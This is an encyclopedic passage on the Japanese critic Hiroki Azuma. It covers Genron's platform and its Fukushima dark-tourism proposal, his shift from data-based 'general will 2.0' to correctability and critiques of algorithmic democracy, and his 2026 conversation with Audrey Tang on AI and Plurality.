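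For years the café streamed its events on Niconico, a large Japanese video site. In October 2020 Genron launched its own platform, Shirasu, where viewers buy single programmes or subscribe to a channel. Other speakers can also run channels there. Owning the platform gives Genron more control over prices and the atmosphere among viewers, but the small company also has to maintain the software.

### The plan for Fukushima in 2036

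In the autumn of 2012 Azuma proposed turning the site of the Fukushima Daiichi plant into a tourist destination. It became Genron's best-known and most disputed public project. Ryall, in *Fukushima holiday village proposed to tap fascination with disaster*, counts eight experts on Azuma's team. They included Hiroshi Kainuma, a sociologist who had written a book on the origins of Fukushima's "nuclear village". According to *Cultural critic Azuma wants to turn Fukushima nuclear plant into tourist spot*, a 2013 press report, the group held seminars and also ran workshops in Minami-Sōma, a city badly affected by the accident.

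The plan was for tourists to visit the ruins in 2036, twenty-five years after the accident. According to the Japan Disasters Digital Archive's *Fukushima Kanko Project*, it assumed that workers would by then have decontaminated the area thoroughly and that ordinary people could come within a few hundred metres of the plant without protective clothing. The team wanted to start working out immediately what should draw people there, what to build and what to show them. One of its proposals was "Fukushima Gate Village", a new community on the edge of the exclusion zone.

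There was a practical reason to start so early, because engineers who dismantle a plant also decide, intentionally or not, what later generations will be able to see. People in Hiroshima argued for years over whether to demolish the ruined dome that is now the city's best-known memorial, and demolition could not have been undone.

Azuma's model was Chernobyl, where guides were already taking visitors around the site of the 1986 accident. In April 2013 he went there with Kainuma and other team members, and Genron published their findings as the *Chernobyl Dark Tourism Guide*. "Dark tourism" is the usual term for visits to places of death or disaster. The Fukushima proposals came out as a second book that November. In *Opening the Door to Fukushima*, Yanaka (2013) announced an exhibition of related works at the Genron Café and other nearby venues from 24 to 28 December.

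By then the project had caused much argument. About 150,000 people were still evacuees in the autumn of 2013, and many could not know whether they would ever go home. The Japanese title used *kankō*, the ordinary word for sightseeing, which sounded frivolous to people who had lost their houses. Foreign headlines about a "holiday village" made it sound worse. International Business Times' *Fukushima opposition squashes hopes for future tours of nuclear plant* later reported that resistance had ended the idea.

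Kainuma also turned against the project. He and Azuma exchanged open letters in the *Mainichi* newspaper in 2015, in which Kainuma objected to the burden that the project and its name had placed on people in Fukushima.

Azuma answered that the public ought to see the plant being taken apart. He also defended the tourist's shallow motives. Someone who would never attend a lecture on nuclear safety may join a tour out of curiosity and learn more than they intended. A campaign aimed only at serious people would miss them. This is a good argument for opening the site to visitors, but it does not answer Kainuma's objection. Residents have to live with the place's reputation, and a plan that began in Tokyo gave them little say over whether what visitors learned was worth that.

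Nobody built the Gate Village, but visits to the plant did go ahead. By the end of the 2010s, the plant's operator was taking visitors in ordinary clothes to a viewpoint about a hundred metres from the damaged reactors, well ahead of the date in Azuma's plan. Fukushima Prefecture promotes educational trips to the disaster area as "Hope Tourism", a name that avoids the associations that had hurt Azuma's project. Genron organised tours to Chernobyl for paying customers, and Azuma (2016) returned to the subject in *The World After Dark Tourism*, for the third issue of *Genron*.

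### Money, staff and a new head

Much of *Genron Senki* is about problems in running the company. Azuma writes that a colleague he had trusted with the company's money misspent it in the first year, and that he then took charge himself. The Chernobyl guide sold well, but the Fukushima volume did not. Genron ran short of cash, and Azuma ended up sorting receipts. He had considered accounts and contracts a distraction from the real work, but he concludes in the book that they are the core of a company, because everything else stops when they fail.

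He also criticizes himself as an employer. He kept looking for colleagues who resembled him, in effect other young male critics, and these partnerships tended to break up. By late 2018 several employees had left, and he was exhausted and thinking of closing the business.

Ueda, a specialist in Russian literature and theatre who had come to Genron through the Chernobyl project, took over as head of the company in December 2018. Azuma stayed on as a writer, editor and speaker. Ueda's path from Russian studies to running a Tokyo publishing house is a good example of Azuma's idea of misdelivery. She first appeared at the café in September 2013, when she, Azuma and Kainuma reported on a return visit to Chernobyl. She thought she had spoken so badly that she later asked people not to buy the recording.

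*Genron Senki* is Azuma's side of the story, and the colleagues who left might tell it differently. But he blames his own judgement for a good part of the money troubles, which makes his account of them easier to trust than most founders' memoirs.

### Azuma's work in late 2026

Azuma now edits webゲンロン (Web Genron), the company's online magazine, which publishes essays, interviews and reports from the café. The company has also added a second journal, *Genron y*.

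Azuma has also returned to university teaching. ZEN University's *Faculty* lists him under philosophy, the study of culture and representation, and information society studies. ZEN is a private online university that opened in 2025, and it suits Azuma, who spent years selling lectures over the internet. The same list includes Eiji Ōtsuka, whose theory of narrative consumption Azuma had reworked in 2001, and Shimizu, who was Azuma's guest on the café's first night. The post is consistent with his reasons for founding Genron, because he now teaches without depending on a university to publish his work or find him an audience.

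One of Genron's projects in 2026 is an online index of *dōjinshi*, the small self-published magazines that amateurs and independent writers sell at fairs. It is free to search, and the makers enter their own titles, with tables of contents and keywords. Library catalogues seldom include such magazines, so a reader who wants to trace an influence or learn what people were discussing in a given year may have no sources. According to the introduction to the index, letting things disappear also has some merit, which is perhaps why Genron leaves registration to the makers.

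## How did his views on democracy and technology change?

In 2011, Azuma proposed that governments read people's wishes from the data they leave online and let those wishes limit political debate. By 2023, he was criticizing writers who wanted algorithms to take over politics, and he admitted that his own book had come close to their position. He had never wanted data to rule alone, so the change is smaller than it looks. But he gave up the idea that a people's will exists before anyone argues about it and that a computer could therefore find it.

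### A will formed without debate

*General Will 2.0: Rousseau, Freud, Google* grew out of Azuma's essays for a monthly magazine. The blurb for Kodansha's 2014 English edition recommends it to citizens who find caring about politics "increasingly difficult and false". Azuma wanted a democracy that would take account of such people without requiring them to become activists first.

Azuma started from Rousseau's *Social Contract* (1762), which distinguishes the will of all from the general will. The will of all is the sum of the members' private wishes, and it can be mistaken. The general will is what the community wills in common, and Rousseau held that it is always right. He wrote that the general will is the "sum of the differences" left after removing the pluses and minuses that cancel out among the private wills. Azuma took this arithmetic literally. As Teraoka explains, he thought of the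 will of all as a sum of scalars, which have only a size, and of the general will as a sum of vectors, which also have a direction.

Suppose five households disagree about where on a straight road their bus stop should be. Three want it further east, by 300, 200 and 50 metres, and two want it further west, by 250 and 200. Adding the distances without their directions gives 1,000 metres, which doesn't show where to put the stop. If east is positive and west is negative, the sum is 550 − 450 = 100, an average of 20 metres east per household. This average takes every household's preference into account, although none of them asked for it.

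Suppose the household that wanted 50 metres east joins its two western neighbours, and all three agree to demand 250 metres west. The sum becomes 500 − 750 = −250, so the stop moves 50 metres west although nobody's needs have changed. Rousseau feared factions for this reason. He wrote that well-informed citizens would always reach a good general will if they had no "communication" with one another. Azuma concluded that the general will needs no debate, and he called this "politics without communication". Hannah Arendt and Jürgen Habermas, the best-known theorists of public debate, had held almost the opposite view, that people become citizens by speaking to one another in public.

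He thought this also solved an old puzzle about Rousseau, who seems a near-totalitarian in his political theory but a passionate loner in his novels and memoirs. In an excerpt from his later book on tourism, Urbanomic's *Politics and its Outside*, Azuma explains that the general will was meant to give people who dislike company a society without requiring them to be sociable.

The best objection to this reading is in *Rousseau meets Azuma*, a piece of fiction by Roth and Schäfer. In it, Azuma meets an old man in Geneva who is reading *General Will 2.0* and seems to be Rousseau himself. The old man points out that *communication* could mean a tie between people in eighteenth-century French, and that Rousseau's next sentence is about factions. Rousseau was probably objecting to lobbying, not conversation. This interpretation fits the passage better. In the bus-stop example, the bloc made the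 result worse, but a neighbour who warned the others about a blind corner would have improved it.

### Google as a collective unconscious

Azuma thought that Google had a way of collecting a nation's wishes without asking for them, which Rousseau had lacked. People leave records of what they search for, buy and complain about, and then forget those records. Azuma compared them to Freud's unconscious because they contain wants that people would not state in public or have not noticed in themselves.

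Teraoka lists the parallels. Freud thought the unconscious had no sense of time, and a search engine keeps old remarks beside new ones. Freud also thought the unconscious had no word for "no", and Google's ranking counted a link in a page's favour even when it came from someone attacking that page. The time and place of a post can also give its author away, much like a slip of the tongue. The second parallel is weak, since by 2011 Google's engineers were already demoting sites that they considered poor.

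In *情報と哲学* ("Information and Philosophy"), a foreword for a computing society's magazine, Azuma (2013) later explained why information appealed to him as a philosopher. He wrote that philosophers since Kant have divided the world into what we can perceive and something hidden behind it. Information fits neither half, because nobody can perceive it as such, but engineers can measure it in gigabytes and store it on a disc. If the general will were information, then even something that elusive would become measurable.

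In *Not Political, but Database, Animals*, a later English summary of the argument, Azuma predicted that a direct, real-time link between data and government could produce the worst kind of populism. He proposed a "semi-transparent interface" between the two. His example was Niconico, where viewers' comments float across the picture. Politicians debating there can see bored or mocking comments pass over their own faces. The comments do not decide anything, but a speaker who ignores them soon looks foolish. Teraoka compares this with the Japanese expression "reading the air", which means sensing what a situation allows.

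In a 2013 lecture, Azuma compared the general will to a budget, because a government cannot carry out even an excellent policy if it lacks the money or if people's feelings will not support it. This is the clearest version of his proposal, and it shows why it was always a bit unfair to call him a believer in government by algorithm, although his inconsistent terminology added to the confusion. In the book's diagram, which Roth and Schäfer reproduce, "general will 2.0" is the database itself, but in the English summary Azuma uses the name for the interface.

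The old man in Geneva has a harder question about who decides what records to collect, how to combine them and what to show on the screen. Even in the bus-stop example, someone had already chosen the road and the five households. The data would miss people who are seldom online, and those who are online never agreed to have their chatter with friends treated as a political statement. Teraoka is more hopeful, because ordinary debate also leaves out people whose lack of interest in politics may not be their own fault. But he accepts that the system could be used for surveillance and manipulation.

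Edward Snowden's disclosures about American surveillance were in the news when Azuma said in his lecture that a state would probably have to monitor the desires visible online and sometimes suppress them. He gave hate speech as an example and acknowledged the threat to free expression. But if the state decides which desires are dangerous, those desires no longer limit the state very much.

### The tourist between nation and market

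Azuma presented his prize-winning *Philosophy of the Tourist* (2017) as a sequel to *General Will 2.0*. He was still interested in people who ignore politics, but now considered what they do when they travel. In an earlier book, *Weak Ties* (2014), he had distinguished villagers, who stay in one community, from travellers, who belong to none. Tourists belong to one community and occasionally visit others.

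Tourists interest Azuma because he thinks the world now has two mismatched layers. Politics is still national, and it often follows the German jurist Carl Schmitt's rule that politics means telling friends from enemies. Consumption is global, and people satisfy their needs as consumers without caring about nations. The same person may vote for a nationalist and buy a phone from the country that the nationalist attacks. A tourist moves between the layers, spending money abroad without making friends or enemies of the people there. Kettler (2024), in a review of *Philosophy of the Tourist*, points out that the home state protects the tourist through citizenship, while the world market does so through its need for customers.

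Azuma found support in Kant, who argued in 1795 that lasting peace required a right to visit foreign countries and that trade would discourage war. In a preface to the English edition, Azuma therefore opposed banning Russian tourists. This is consistent with his argument, but people who support their government continue to do so when they travel.

His main opponents are Michael Hardt and Antonio Negri, who in *Empire* (2000) put their hopes in the "multitude", all the different people who resist global capitalism from inside it. Azuma objects that they never explain how people with so little in common come to act together. He considers their faith that it will happen another case of negative theology. His alternative is the "postal multitude", named after his theory of misdelivery. He writes that demonstrators have solidarity without communication, while tourists have communication without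 solidarity. As in his plan for Fukushima, he counts on idle curiosity, which brings even people with no interest in art to the Louvre.

He supports this with network theory. If a thousand people stand in a ring and each knows only the ten nearest, a message between two of them takes about fifty steps on average. If one in a hundred of those ties is moved to a random person, the average falls by well over half, though most people's friends still know one another. A few accidental contacts can thus bring people in a large network much closer together, and Azuma thinks tourists create such contacts. But the moved ties in the model are permanent, whereas most tourists go home and never contact the people they met again. His argument works only if some of these encounters last, or at least change how the visitor behaves afterwards.

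Tourism scholars were also doubtful. In *A Philosophy of the Tourist by Hiroki Azuma*, Masutani (2018) reports on several meetings about Azuma's book. People in his field already knew that travel has unplanned effects and that the industry stages many of the "authentic" scenes visitors come across. Masutani thinks Azuma assumes that tourists are basically good. Tourism can spread stereotypes and disrupt the places people visit, and many people cannot afford it. Its history also includes battlefield tours, so it is hard to see tourism as outside national politics. He still values the book for explaining tourism clearly and giving it philosophical importance. His criticisms leave room for a smaller but reasonable claim, that tourism sometimes brings together people who would never have chosen to meet.

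### Rules that change in use

The second half of the tourist book was an unfinished sketch about the family, a subject Azuma returned to in *The Philosophy of Correctability* (2023). Penguin's *Philosophy of Correctability* (2026) lists 17 November 2026 as the publication date of the English edition.

Philosophers have often contrasted the open city, where citizens debate, with the closed household. Les Livres de Philosophie's *Hiroki Azuma : Philosophy of Correctability* (2026) explains that Azuma reconsidered this contrast after families shut themselves in during the pandemic. A family is closed, since strangers cannot join it at will, but it keeps changing its rules about who belongs. Marriages and adoptions bring in new members, and some people count a dog as part of the family. Its members may share no single feature, only the overlapping likenesses that Ludwig Wittgenstein called family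 resemblance.

Azuma's account of rules comes from Saul Kripke's 1982 book on Wittgenstein. Suppose you have never added numbers as large as 57, and you now work out that 68 + 57 = 125. A sceptic says the answer should be 5, because by "plus" you always meant "quus", which gives the same results as plus when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. All your earlier sums fit both rules. Kripke argued that no fact about your past, including what was in your mind, can prove the sceptic wrong, and that our only basis for saying someone is adding is that their answers agree with those of a community.

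For Azuma, the community is not fixed either. When someone answers 5, the others can exclude that person or change the rule. If they change it, they may say afterwards that this is what the rule had meant all along. They would hardly ever do this in arithmetic, but many voters who supported same-sex marriage thought they were recognizing what marriage had always been about. Azuma calls this capacity correctability (*teisei kanōsei*). It explains how a community can change and remain itself, but not which changes are good.

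In the second half of the book he applied this to Rousseau, now treating the general will as something people discover in retrospect. They make a decision, live with it and come to regard it as what they had wanted, until somebody persuades them otherwise. So the database contains no finished will for a computer to extract. In the bus-stop example, the households might learn what they want only after using the new stop for a month.

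This is his main objection to what he calls "AI democracy". One of his targets was the economist Yūsuke Narita, who proposed in 2022 that algorithms should infer people's wishes from data and choose policies, leaving politicians as little more than mascots. Azuma added that such systems represent people only as members of groups. A lender's model can estimate how often people with a certain job and address fail to repay, but a borrower who protests that she is different only gives the model another piece of data. Engineers can retrain a model when it makes mistakes, so Azuma's objection is strongest where the people affected cannot challenge the result or change what the system measures.

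Despite this criticism, he kept parts of the 2011 proposal. He still thought that rational debate reaches too few people, and that feelings and private habits matter in politics. But he withdrew the claim that data could reveal an already existing general will, and he no longer treated conversation as a source of distortion. The later book ends by discussing dialogue and Alexis de Tocqueville's account of America, where citizens noisily formed associations for all kinds of purposes.

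### Azuma and Audrey Tang

Azuma's next major book, *Heiwa to Orokasa* ("Peace and Stupidity"), came out in December 2025. According to the National Diet Library's catalogue, it is a 498-page collection, mostly of essays from his journal, about visits to places with memories of war, including Ukraine, the former Yugoslavia and Vietnam. Its theory of peace starts from "not thinking". As in his earlier books, Azuma looks for political value in people who would rather pay attention to something else.

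Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, used a language model to read it on a flight to Japan to meet Azuma at ZEN University. She made a slide comparing his ideas with her own and showed it to him backstage. The transcript of their conversation appeared on 15 March 2026. Tang promotes "Plurality", an approach to technology meant to help people cooperate without erasing their differences. She said AI should work like a hearing aid, which lets people hear more voices, rather than a filter that removes all but the approved ones.

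Azuma replied by citing the narrator of Dostoevsky's *Notes from Underground*, who insists that two plus two equals five because he cannot bear a world where reason has settled everything. Azuma thought most democratic technology still helped people who accept that the answer is four, and he wanted to know how it could reach those who refuse to take part at all. In 2011 he had expected their data to represent them, but he now wanted politics to accommodate their refusal.

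Azuma and Tang agreed that trying to maximize a score is dangerous, because people who do not improve it start to look like noise. Azuma worried that users were already changing how they expressed themselves to suit AI. He also thought AI development was moving towards taking over people's tasks rather than extending their abilities. Tang compared handing over a task to sending a robot to the gym in one's place. She judged a use of AI by whether people could eventually do without it, as she and Azuma no longer needed her slide once they were talking.

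Tang's best example of correctability was Taiwan's system for distributing masks in 2020. Her government had tried to put everyone the same distance from a supply. The opposition studied the public data and found this unfair, because ten kilometres might take ten minutes by metro in a city but mean a three-hour wait for a bus in the countryside. The government adopted the opposition's alternative within three days. This is Tang's own account of her government's work, but it suggests an answer to Roth and Schäfer's question about who selects the data. Officials will sometimes choose badly, so their opponents must be able to see and replace their choices.

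Azuma was less confident that this could work for a whole state. He supported Plurality but said that elections push people into Schmitt's division between friends and enemies. He gave the example of his friend Takahiro Anno, the engineer who leads the Japanese party Team Mirai. Asked about the American attack on Iran, Anno had said he did not yet have enough information. Azuma thought this was honest but that voters expect a politician to take a position. Tang replied that, just as light can behave as a wave or a particle, politicians should be able to take sides when they must without losing sight of what people on different sides share. Azuma liked the comparison but doubted that many people could do both.

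They disagreed most about the nation-state. Tang expected cross-border networks to make it gradually less relevant. Azuma hoped for this too but was not optimistic, because he thought nationalism had grown stronger as the world became more connected, at least in Japan. He also said that a state has to take a single position in diplomacy and war, and that forcing many opinions into one often involves violence. His argument is stronger on this point, since open-source projects can split when their members disagree, but a country usually can't do so peacefully.

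He was equally doubtful that Plurality could stop the story of the Singularity, the moment when machine intelligence is supposed to transform everything. He called that story a new version of Marxism, with engineers in charge of the end of history. Azuma (2025) had already made the comparison in *トランプ2.0時代を生きる* ("Living in the Age of Trump 2.0") when discussing Elon Musk. There he accepted that humanity makes progress but called the promise of sudden transformation an illusion that is useful to swindlers. He also thought that people cannot live without a story about themselves, so critics of bad stories need to offer better ones, even though large stories tend to leave minorities out.

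At ZEN, he said that literature once helped people sympathize across political divisions, but that words now divide them. He suggested that making things together might help bring them closer.
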